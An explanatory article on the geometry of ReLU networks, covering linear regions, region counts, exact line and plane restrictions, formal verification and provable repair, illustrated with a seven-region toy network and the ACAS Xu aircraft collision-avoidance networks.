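# Understanding and verifying neural networks through low-dimensional geometry

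## How a trained network divides its inputs into linear regions

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The inputs might be sensor readings or the brightness of pixels, and the outputs might be scores for the actions a machine could take. The function depends on thousands or even billions of adjustable constants, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes the resulting function as an explicit rule, so engineers mostly learn what it does by testing inputs and looking at the outputs.

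In a large family of networks, each network's function consists of flat pieces joined along their edges. If the network has few inputs, a computer can list these pieces exactly. If it has many, the computer can do the same along a line or across a plane through the space of possible inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, used such lists to map the advice of a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, and to check a network that balances a pendulum. The approach suits small networks best, and many of these are in use. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) note in *SyReNN* that engineers run small models directly on devices with little computing power.

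### Neurons, switches and affine functions

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the results and another constant called a bias, and applies a fixed operation to the sum. A layer is a group of neurons that all read the same inputs. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the layers between the network's inputs and its final outputs are called hidden layers.

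The weighted sum plus a constant is an affine function, so its graph is flat (a line for one input, a plane for two). If neurons did nothing else, stacking them would be pointless, because an affine function of an affine function is still affine. The fixed operation lets the network compute functions that are not affine. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the most common activation function in neural networks. Its graph has two flat halves and a bend at zero. Smooth activation functions have no flat halves, so dividing their inputs into linear regions gives only an approximation of the network.

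A ReLU neuron therefore acts like a switch. When its sum is positive the neuron is on and passes the sum along unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The list of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input is the activation pattern. Now hold the pattern fixed. Every ReLU becomes multiplication by 1 or by 0, and the bends are gone. For a network with two hidden layers, write W₁, W₂, W₃ for the tables of weights, b₁, b₂, b₃ for the biases, and D₁, D₂ for diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Then

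f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

and multiplying out gives

f(x) = (W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The first bracket is one matrix of slopes and the second is one constant vector, so the network is a single affine function for any fixed activation pattern, however many layers it has.

The formula holds only for inputs that produce the pattern, and those inputs satisfy one inequality per neuron. For neuron i in the first layer, the inequality is (W₁x + b₁)ᵢ > 0 if the neuron is on and ≤ 0 if it is off. For neuron i in the second layer, the same condition applies to (W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)ᵢ, which is also affine in x because D₁ is fixed. Each inequality restricts x to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a linear region. It has flat faces and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

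These inequalities pick out exactly the right inputs, even though the second layer's formula assumes the first layer's pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show this one layer at a time in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first layer's sums don't depend on any pattern. When those sums have the assumed signs, the second layer's actual sums match the formula, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

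*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) works through a numerical example of how to describe a network around a single input. The method takes little computation. It runs the input through the network, records the pattern of which neurons are on, multiplies the matrices, and writes down the inequalities. This gives a complete description of the network around that input and the exact limits within which the description holds. The paper also gives a simple example of a pattern that never occurs. In a network with two neurons that switch on when x + y > −1 and when x + y > 0, the second can't be on while the first is off, so only three of the four patterns have any inputs.

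### A network with seven regions

A slightly bigger network shows nearly everything that matters later on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden neurons and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x1), h3 = ReLU(x2)

y1 = h1 + h2 + h3, y2 = 1 − h2 − h3

We can treat the outputs as scores for two possible actions, where the network selects the action with the higher score. The choice then depends on the margin y1 − y2 = h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 − 1, which is positive where the network selects the first action.

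Each of the three neurons switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs: x2 = x1 + 0.5 for the first, x1 = 0 for the second, and x2 = 0 for the third. These lines cut the plane into seven regions, with a small triangle in the middle, so only seven of the eight possible on/off patterns occur.

| h1, h2, h3 | Inputs in the region | Margin y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5 | −1 |
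| off, on, off | x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 2x1 − 1 |
| off, off, on | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5 (the triangle) | 2x2 − 1 |
| off, on, on | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x2 ≤ x1 + 0.5 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 1 |
| on, off, off | x2 ≤ 0, x2 > x1 + 0.5 | −x1 + x2 − 1.5 |
| on, off, on | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0, x2 > x1 + 0.5 | −x1 + 3x2 − 1.5 |
| on, on, on | x1 > 0, x2 > x1 + 0.5 | x1 + 3x2 − 1.5 |

The missing pattern is on, on, off. It would need x1 > 0, x2 > x1 + 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0, but the first two conditions imply x2 > 0.5.

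The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero and the preference flips. The margin is affine within each region, so the boundary is straight there. Setting each entry in the last column to zero and keeping only the solutions that lie in that entry's region gives four pieces. From below, the boundary follows x1 = 0.5 up to (0.5, 0), then x1 + x2 = 0.5 to (0, 0.5), then −x1 + 3x2 = 1.5 to (−1.5, 0), and finally x2 = x1 + 1.5 toward the lower left. The three corners are the points where the boundary meets the neurons' switching lines.

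The boundaries of neurons in deeper layers bend in the same way. Suppose the network had a second hidden layer containing a neuron ReLU(h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 − 1). Its sum is the margin, so it would switch on and off along the bent line just described. At (0.5, 0), for example, h3 turns off as x2 falls below zero, so the term 2x2 drops out of the sum and the line where the sum is zero changes direction. A first-layer neuron has a straight boundary because it takes the network's inputs directly, whereas a later neuron takes quantities whose slopes change at earlier boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these boundaries bent hyperplanes (a hyperplane is the flat boundary that corresponds to a line in two dimensions) and show that they can bend only where they meet a boundary from an earlier layer. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing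 the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw a network whose first three neurons also make seven regions, and whose single second-layer neuron has a boundary that passes through six of them and closes into a ring.

Once we know the pieces, we can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs by checking only their corners. For example, suppose the claim is that the network scores the first action higher everywhere on the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0.3 to 1. Only one switching line, x2 = x1 + 0.5, crosses the square. It divides the square into a triangle with corners (0.3, 0.8), (0.5, 1) and (0.3, 1), where all three neurons are on, and a five-sided piece with corners (0.3, 0.3), (1, 0.3), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.3, 0.8), where h1 is off. Every point in a convex piece is a weighted average of the piece's corners. Because the margin is affine on each piece, its value at any point is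 the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it can't be lower than the lowest corner value.

On the five-sided piece, in the order above, the margins are 0.2, 1.6, 3, 2 and 1.2. On the triangle they are 1.2, 2 and 1.8. All are positive, which completes the proof. The smallest margin anywhere on the square is 0.2, at (0.3, 0.3). Sotoudeh and Thakur state the general version, which is that checking the corners of each piece is enough to show that every input in a set leads to an output in some convex target set with flat faces. Checking only the four corners of the square would not have been enough, because the margin can fall below zero along a crease between them.

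### How many regions there are

Seven pieces are easy to list. Listing them all stays possible only if their number doesn't grow too fast, and that growth depends far more on the number of inputs than on anything else.

For one hidden layer, the number of regions follows from a classical result about lines and planes. If m neurons have boundaries in general position, meaning no accidental coincidences, then p inputs give C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, p) regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For three neurons and two inputs, that is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street has drawings for eight neurons and two inputs, where only 37 of the 256 conceivable patterns can occur in the plane.

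Depth can change this dramatically. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to choose the weights so that every layer folds its input space like a sheet of paper. The combination ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), for instance, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. It lays the second interval on top of the first, so any bend that a later layer adds appears in both. Repeat the folding in each layer and the copies multiply. For L hidden layers of n neurons each (with n at least p), the number of regions can reach at least

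⌊n/p⌋^(p(L−1)) × (C(n, 0) + … + C(n, p)),

where ⌊n/p⌋ is n/p rounded down. This grows exponentially with the number of layers. The ceiling for any network is 2 to the power of the number of neurons, one region for each conceivable pattern.

Hanin and Rolnick studied how many regions networks typically have, rather than how many they can have with carefully chosen weights. They proved that for random weights, under some conditions on how large the slopes can get and how the biases spread out, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (Tm)^p/p!, where p is the input dimension, m is the total number of neurons and T is a constant. From a less formal argument, they expected about m^p/p! regions in the whole input space. Neither formula includes the number of layers, so how the neurons are stacked hardly matters for the average. The theorem does not guarantee that its conditions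 still hold after training, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The counts began near m²/2, dipped a little, recovered, and never rose sharply.

Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of points and then listed every region. The table compares their average region counts for networks with four inputs to the values given by the two formulas.

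| Hidden layers of 16 neurons | Regions that chosen weights can reach, at least | m^p/p! | Average count after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,731 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 644,352 | 43,691 | 42,243 |
| 3 | about 165 million | 221,184 | about 223,000 |
| 4 | about 42 billion | 699,051 | about 624,000 |

The typical-case estimate is close throughout, while the worst-case figure is off by a factor of more than 60,000 by the fourth layer. The estimate is less accurate with five inputs, where the largest network had about 5 million regions against an estimate of 8.9 million. These are toy problems, but harder problems don't necessarily produce more regions. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave networks of fixed size increasing numbers of randomly labelled points to fit, and the trained networks ended up with markedly fewer regions, often along with poor decision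 boundaries. So the number of regions is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

Training also moves the boundaries between regions. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) counted how often neurons switch on or off along straight lines between records in a breast cancer dataset. After training, neurons switched less often between two records of the same class and more often between records of different classes, which is roughly where one would want a classifier to be more complex.

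Typical networks are therefore much simpler than the worst case, but the exponent p in m^p/p! is still the number of inputs. By this estimate, a network of 300 neurons has 45,000 regions if it has two inputs, about 20 billion if it has five, and more than 10¹⁸ if it has ten. Gaines and Bi searched for the regions of a 128-neuron network that predicts house prices from eight inputs, and stopped after 8 million with no sign that the search was close to finishing.

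Gaines and Bi proved that in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where a neighbour is a region on the other side of a shared face. This holds for any width and depth and for all but a vanishingly rare set of weights. Each face separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. Gaines and Bi build up the network one neuron at a time and show by induction that this ratio never exceeds 2d, using the fact that each piece of a new neuron's boundary splits exactly one existing region in two. In the seven-region example, each of the three lines is divided into three pieces, which gives nine faces and an average of 18/7, or about 2.6, neighbours per region, compared with a limit of 4.

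This helps anyone who wants to walk through a network region by region. A network with 128 neurons gives 128 inequalities for each region, but on average only a handful are real walls and the rest are redundant. Gaines and Bi also bounded the number of walls between any two regions by (m + 1)^ℓ, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of hidden layers. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In their networks for digits, photographs and house prices, however, the regions that contain training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, so the average may understate the count for the regions people care about.

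There is probably no fast way to count the regions of every network, even without listing them. Stargalla and colleagues proved that the exact count is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. With two or more hidden layers, deciding whether the network has more than one region, and so is not just a single affine function, is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution). Unless standard beliefs about computation are false, no fast algorithm can approximate the count even to within an exponential factor. These results concern the worst case, so listing the regions of a particular small network may still be feasible.

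Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in use, and show a network with six hidden neurons that has three, four, five or seven regions depending on the definition. The definitions differ on, for example, whether two adjacent regions with the same affine function count as one. All six give seven regions for the network in the worked example. The choice of definition hardly matters for proofs, since splitting a region in two only adds some corners to check.

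### Slices, properties and proofs

If the number of inputs is the obstacle, one can study the network on a slice, which is a line segment or flat polygon in the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a made-up network that scores loan applications by age and income. An applicant who earns $30,000 at age 20 and expects to earn $50,000 at 30 moves along a line segment in the plane of ages and incomes. On that segment, the network has three affine pieces, with breaks at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔, which together describe how it scores the applicant at every age from 20 to 30. The complete list of regions and affine functions on a slice is called an exact restriction of the network.

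Sotoudeh and Thakur describe earlier methods as either exact but exponential in time, or fast but imprecise. Restricting the inputs to fewer dimensions allows a method to be both fast and precise. By a bound that Qi and colleagues prove, a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons each has at most 17⁴ = 83,521 linear pieces on a line. Typical networks have far fewer.

A property is a precise statement that must hold for every input in a stated set, like the claim about the square. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits a property into a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. In the standard example, the inputs are all those whose coordinates each differ from a reference input's by at most some small ε, and the output condition is that the network gives them the same label as the reference input. Formal verification means either proving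 that a property holds for every input in the set or finding an input that breaks it. As *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, this is also NP-hard in general, though the tools have improved quickly in recent years.

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network has a given property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Given enough time, a complete verifier can settle any property.

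Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, and the seven-region network shows why. Suppose we want to prove that y1 stays below 2.1 on the square from 0.3 to 1. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. It finds that h1 is at most 0.2 and that h2 and h3 are at most 1, so y1 is at most 2.2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The three maxima can't occur together, because h1 reaches 0.2 only where x1 = 0.3 and h2 reaches 1 only where x1 = 1. *FAME* (2026) describes this outcome, where the property is true but the verifier can't prove it, as a "don't know" state. Checking the six corners proves the property, since y1 is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 2. Complete verifiers reach the same certainty in other ways, such as splitting a problem into smaller ones until the quick bounds are tight enough.

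The case for low-dimensional analysis is that it explains a trained model and lets us prove properties of it. Both are true for the seven-region network. Its table shows which inputs matter in each region and why the decision boundary has corners, and the proof about the square takes at most eight lines of arithmetic.

For a network in practical use, it isn't obvious that a list of linear regions can explain its behaviour or prove properties of it. A table with 624,000 rows is exact but explains very little to a human reader, so an explanation depends on finding some order among the regions, or a slice that passes through the behaviour someone wants to understand. Checking a slice doesn't prove a property for the whole input space. A plane through a five-dimensional space contains infinitely many inputs but has no volume in that space, and a dangerous input may lie just beside it. A proof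 for the whole space has to cover the billions of regions, either by checking each one or by finding a way to settle most of them without doing so.

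## Aircraft collision avoidance in exact two-dimensional slices

The aircraft networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur mapped have 300 neurons and five inputs, which suggests about 20 billion regions across the full input space but only about 45,000 in a two-dimensional slice.

The networks come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) approaches, ACAS Xu gives its own aircraft one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. "Weak left" and "weak right" call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" for 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

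The original system looks up its advice in a table. Its designers modelled each encounter as a sequence of decisions with uncertain outcomes and precomputed a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing some entries where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million situations and a little over 2 gigabytes. That is still too large for the older equipment already in use, which would need something under about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive.

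Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, and the system may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second. So they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to lost separation and five previous advisories. Each small network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier and tested it on these networks, reports that each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in all, which makes 13,305 weights and biases per network. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, but flipping the signs in the last layer gives the more familiar rule of choosing the highest.

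In 10 million simulated encounters, the 45 networks avoided near mid-air collisions about as well as the table, with 1.45 per 10,000 encounters against the table's 1.47. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. Similar averages can hide disagreement in individual states. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the tables' advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of the states where it is to turn. These tables use a different grid from the one in the 2018 study, which may explain part of the disagreement.

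Boniol and colleagues also found a way to replace the networks, by compressing each table into a diagram of yes/no tests that takes up less than 3 megabytes and returns exactly the same advisories. However, the diagrams don't keep the scores, so they can't yet be used to combine advice for several intruders. Meanwhile, the 45 networks have become a standard test case for analysing small networks in safety-critical roles.

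### From a line to a plane

Sotoudeh and Thakur call their method for lines ExactLine. It starts with the two endpoints of a segment and passes them through the network one layer at a time. An affine layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment (or a single point), so it never adds a break. A ReLU layer adds one wherever a neuron's sum passes through zero. If the sum is q at the start of the segment and r at the end, it changes at a constant rate in between, so it reaches zero at the fraction

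α = q / (q − r)

of the way along. If α is between 0 and 1, the neuron switches on the segment. Otherwise it doesn't.

Take the seven-region network and the segment from (−2, 0.25) to (1, 0.25), on which only x1 varies. The first neuron's sum, −x1 + x2 − 0.5, falls from 1.75 to −1.25, so α = 1.75/3 and the neuron switches off at x1 = −0.25. The second neuron's sum rises from −2 to 1, so α = 2/3 and the neuron switches on at x1 = 0. The third neuron's sum is 0.25 everywhere on the segment, so it stays on. That leaves four points at which to run the network:

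| x1 | y1 | y2 | Margin y1 − y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 |

Since the network is affine between neighbouring points, these four rows describe it completely on the segment. The margin falls by 1.75 over the first 1.75 units, so it reaches zero 1.25 units from the start, at x1 = −0.75. Between 0 and 1 it rises from −0.5 to 1.5 and crosses zero at x1 = 0.25. The network selects the second action between these two crossings, neither of which is at a bend, and the first action on the rest of the segment.

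For deeper networks, ExactLine treats each piece as a new segment. The first layer's outputs trace a straight line on each piece, so the same formula gives any breaks that the second layer adds. A break halfway along the line of outputs is also halfway along the piece of inputs, so its position in the input is easy to find. Suppose we add the second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 + 2h2 + 2h3 − 1) from the earlier example, whose sum is the margin. That sum changes sign on the first and last pieces, so ExactLine would add breaks at −0.75 and 0.25, making five pieces in all.

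Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most neurons never switch along a given line, so the number of pieces stays manageable. The method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

SyReNN, their tool for two-dimensional slices, applies the same idea to a polygon, which it stores as a list of corners in order around the edge. For each neuron in a layer, SyReNN computes the sum at every corner. If all the sums have the same sign, the neuron can't switch inside the polygon. If the signs differ, the neuron's switching line crosses exactly two edges. SyReNN finds the two crossing points with the formula for α and cuts the polygon along the line between them. When no neuron in the layer switches inside any of the polygons, SyReNN applies the layer to all the corners and moves to the next layer.

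The square from 0.3 to 1 in the earlier proof shows one such cut. The first neuron's sum is −0.5 at (0.3, 0.3), −1.2 at (1, 0.3), −0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.2 at (0.3, 1). It changes sign at (0.5, 1) on the top edge and at (0.3, 0.8) on the left edge. Cutting the square between these two points gives the triangle and the five-sided piece whose corners were used to complete the proof.

SyReNN is fast largely because it stores the corners of each polygon. Describing polygons by inequalities instead makes it slow to compute what a layer does to them. When Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this with an existing program, it took over 0.1 seconds to pass a single polygon through the first layer of an aircraft network. At that rate, the roughly 30,000 polygons in a typical slice would take almost an hour. SyReNN computes the whole slice in about 0.1 seconds. Its running time could in theory grow exponentially,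 but that didn't happen in any of their experiments. They also worked out a version for three or more dimensions, but found that tracking every face of every piece took too much computation.

The slices are exact only up to rounding error, because SyReNN uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can put a corner very slightly in the wrong place. Someone who needs a strict guarantee can change the program to use exact fractions, or check its results afterwards with exact fractions.

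### What the advisory maps showed

Sotoudeh and Thakur map a network's advice by fixing the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and varying only the intruder's distance and direction. The slice is a rectangle in those two inputs. Plotted around the aircraft receiving the advice, it becomes a view from above, in which the colour at each point shows the advisory for an intruder at that position.

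Most of the network's advice in the maps is sensible. It reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, and advises a strong right turn when the intruder is close by on the left. But in a band behind the aircraft and to its left, the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. There is no matching band on the right. The maps also contain small pockets of strong left or right turns inside areas of weak turns. We can't tell from a map whether the band comes from imperfect training or was already in the table. A weak turn towards an aircraft behind may not always be dangerous, but a developer would want to know about this behaviour before the system flies.

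Earlier maps came from samples. *Reluplex* includes one for a head-on encounter, with a warning that other inputs might produce a wrong advisory that the map doesn't show. Sotoudeh and Thakur confirmed that samples can miss an advisory by varying only the distance in a head-on encounter. ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" on that line in an area that is otherwise "weak left", and their samples along the same line missed it. When they combined many such lines into a grid, the rear band and several pockets appeared, most of which were missing from the sampled map.

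This happens with the seven-region network. Sampling the segment above at x1 = −2, −0.8 and 0.4 gives margins of 1.25, 0.05 and 0.3. The network selects the first action at all three points, so the samples give no sign that it selects the second action over a full unit of the line between them. A grid can miss any feature narrower than its spacing, and nobody knows in advance how narrow the important features are. A finer grid helps, but halving the spacing takes four times as many points in a plane and 32 times as many in five dimensions, and the network's behavior between the points is still uncertain.

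Computing bounds is another way to cover all the points. DeepPoly, a fast, sound but incomplete verifier, encloses each of a network's scores between two affine functions over a whole set of inputs. The map shows an advisory where the bounds rule out all others and is blank elsewhere. Over the full slice, the bounds are so loose that the entire map is blank, so one has to divide the slice into tiles and run DeepPoly on each. With 625 tiles, most of the interesting area is still blank. The main boundaries appear with 10,000 tiles, but they remain imprecise.

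Sotoudeh and Thakur timed both methods on eight slices, which combine four relative headings with a slow and a fast pair of speeds. The exact restrictions had between 30,769 and 38,965 regions, a little below the rough estimate of 45,000. The table gives the range of times in seconds across the eight slices. The two rows come from different computers, so times are comparable only within a row.

| | Exact restriction | DeepPoly, 625 tiles | DeepPoly, 3,025 tiles | DeepPoly, 10,000 tiles |
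|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version (2019) | 10.2–13.0 | 8.2–9.8 | 39.0–46.7 | 127.5–152.5 |
| Later version of SyReNN | 0.09–0.12 | 24.9–27.8 | 118.3–132.4 | 389.7–436.9 |

In 2019, DeepPoly was faster than the exact method only when its map was mostly blank. By the later version, the exact method was more than 200 times as fast as DeepPoly, even when DeepPoly produced its coarsest map. DeepPoly's designers built it to answer yes/no questions about small sets of inputs in many dimensions, where listing the regions exactly would be infeasible. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that it wasn't meant for drawing maps like these. For a map of a large two-dimensional area, there is no reason to accept DeepPoly's approximation.

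### Repairing a whole area at once

People usually try to remove such a band by training the network further on examples from the faulty area. But training uses a finite number of examples, so it can't guarantee the right advisory between them, and it may make the advice worse elsewhere.

Changing the weights directly is hard because each weight helps determine both the region boundaries, where neurons switch, and the affine function inside each region. Changing one weight may therefore put an input in a different region with a different formula, which makes the effect on the output hard to calculate.

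Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two jobs by giving the network two copies of its weights. The activation weights determine which neurons are on, as in the original network, and the value weights determine what those neurons output. The copies start out identical, so the new network initially behaves like the original. A repair that changes only the value weights changes the affine functions inside the regions but leaves the regions where they were.

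Suppose we want the seven-region network to select the first action for every x1 from 0.1 to 1, with x2 still at 0.25. At present it fails between 0.1 and 0.25. Let the repair add a constant δ to the value of the second neuron, h2, whenever that neuron is on, but leave the switch at x1 = 0. The margin on this stretch becomes 2(x1 + δ) − 0.5. The stretch lies in a single region, so the margin is positive everywhere on it if it is positive at both ends:

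2(0.1 + δ) − 0.5 > 0 and 2(1 + δ) − 0.5 > 0.

Any δ above 0.15 satisfies both inequalities. These two conditions on δ replace a condition on infinitely many inputs. If the stretch crossed several regions, we would need the same check at the ends of each piece. In a plane, we would need it at every corner of every polygon.

This can introduce jumps that the original network does not have. With δ = 0.2, the margin jumps from −0.5 to −0.1 as x1 passes zero, because h2 is already 0.2 when it switches on. The formulas of neighboring regions can therefore give different values at a corner they share, so the repair has to check each formula there.

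An aircraft network often has more than 30,000 corners, and in 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur found it too slow to solve for many weights together, so they changed one weight at a time. For a single weight, the condition at each corner holds over some range of changes, and a simple sweep finds the change that lies in the most ranges. The algorithm makes the best single change it can find, then looks for the next. They tried three repairs: removing the pockets of strong turns, replacing the weak left turns in the rear band, and making the boundary between strong left and strong right symmetrical. They also checked whether the repairs carried over to a slice on which both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster.

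| Repair | Conditions met on the repaired slice | Conditions met on the faster slice |
|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% before, 99.994% after | 99.3% before, 99.7% after |
| Rear band | 99.6% before, 99.98% after | 99.7% before, 99.8% after |
| Symmetry | 88.5% before, 97.0% after | 88.9% before, 95.6% after |

The percentages start high because most conditions only require the network to keep an advisory that was already right, so the share of failures removed is more informative. On the repaired slice, about 98% of the failures disappeared for the pockets, 95% for the band and 74% for the symmetry. Changing about five weights was enough to make the band disappear from the map of that slice. The repairs partly carried over to the faster slice, where the figures were roughly 57%, 33% and 60%. The percentages in the table are rounded, so the figure for the band is especially uncertain.

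None of the three repairs met every condition, so none amounts to a proof, even on its own slice. The symmetry repair also did some damage on the faster slice, changing a small area from "weak left" to "strong right".

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) removed the first of these weaknesses. When the switches don't move, the network's output depends linearly on all the value weights in any one layer, so a repair can adjust a whole layer at once. (Adjusting two layers together would multiply unknowns by each other, so the output would no longer be linear in them.) Each corner then contributes linear inequalities, and finding the smallest change that satisfies them all is a linear program, a standard problem that existing software solves quickly. The solution meets the condition at every point of the chosen slices. If there is no solution, that proves no change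 to that layer's value weights can meet the condition, which further training could never prove.

On an aircraft network, this repair took under 22 seconds. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it caused no loss of accuracy on inputs the network had already handled correctly, and that it also corrected 95% of similar faults outside the repaired set. They also tried further training, which ran for over an hour without success. It increased the number of mistakes on the sampled points it was supposed to fix from three to 181. The retrained network also lost 12% of its accuracy elsewhere, though it corrected 96% of the similar faults. The results outside the repaired slices come from test points, so the guarantee covers only the slices.

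*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) takes a different approach to repair. It adjusts a small number of neurons until the network is guaranteed to have a given property, and its tests include ACAS Xu. Another option is to leave the network unchanged and override it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a "safety net" that keeps parts of the original table for areas where a verifier can't confirm that the network agrees with the table.

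### Inputs off the slice

An advisory map covers a single moment, so it can show that a particular advisory looks wrong, but not that a series of reasonable-looking advisories keeps two aircraft apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed how encounters unfold when the aircraft keeps following the networks' advice. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that only flies straight, and still found the system unsafe.

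Even for a single advisory, the map is exact only for one heading, one pair of speeds and one of the 45 networks. The repair that nearly eliminated the fault on one slice left perhaps two thirds of the rear band on the faster slice. Taking 100 values for each of the three fixed inputs would give a million slices per network. At 0.1 seconds per slice, computing them would take about 28 hours, or 52 days for all 45 networks. This is feasible and would be a far better search for faults than sampling single points, but it would still leave gaps between the slices.

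The pendulum controller in the 2019 paper has only two inputs, so a plane can cover every state of interest. For the aircraft networks, covering the states outside the two-dimensional slices requires a proof that lets all five inputs vary together.

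## Proving safety properties of the aircraft networks over all five inputs

Proofs over all five inputs usually start with a set of ten properties from *Reluplex*. Researchers still use these properties to test new verifiers. The table shows three of them. The distance to the intruder (ρ) is in feet and the speeds are in feet per second. The direction to the intruder (θ) and its relative heading (ψ) are in radians. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

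| Property | In words | Inputs | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" has a reasonably good score | ρ ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145, intruder's speed ≤ 60 | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict" | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960 | The score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest |
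| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, any θ and ψ, own speed from 100 to 1,200, intruder's speed from 0 to 1,200 | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |

All five inputs vary in each of these properties, but by very different amounts. Property 7 covers the full input range of one network. By volume, property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of that range, and property 3 about one part in 40 million. So a proof of property 3 applies only to the network's advice in one narrow kind of head-on encounter.

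### Reluplex and the difficulty of the problem

Reluplex searches the box of allowed inputs for one that violates the property. For a fixed activation pattern the network is affine, so a linear program can check whether any input with that pattern violates the property. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to try one by one.

Reluplex therefore delays choosing a pattern for as long as it can. It treats each neuron's sum and output as two separate variables and applies the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from trial values and repairs one violated condition at a time. Along the way, the values may break the ReLU rule. For example, if a neuron has a sum of 0 but an output of 0.5, Reluplex can raise the sum to 0.5 and then repair any conditions this violates in the previous layer.

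Reluplex splits the problem in two only after repairing the same neuron five times, with the neuron on in one branch and off in the other. Each choice narrows the possible values of other neurons. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

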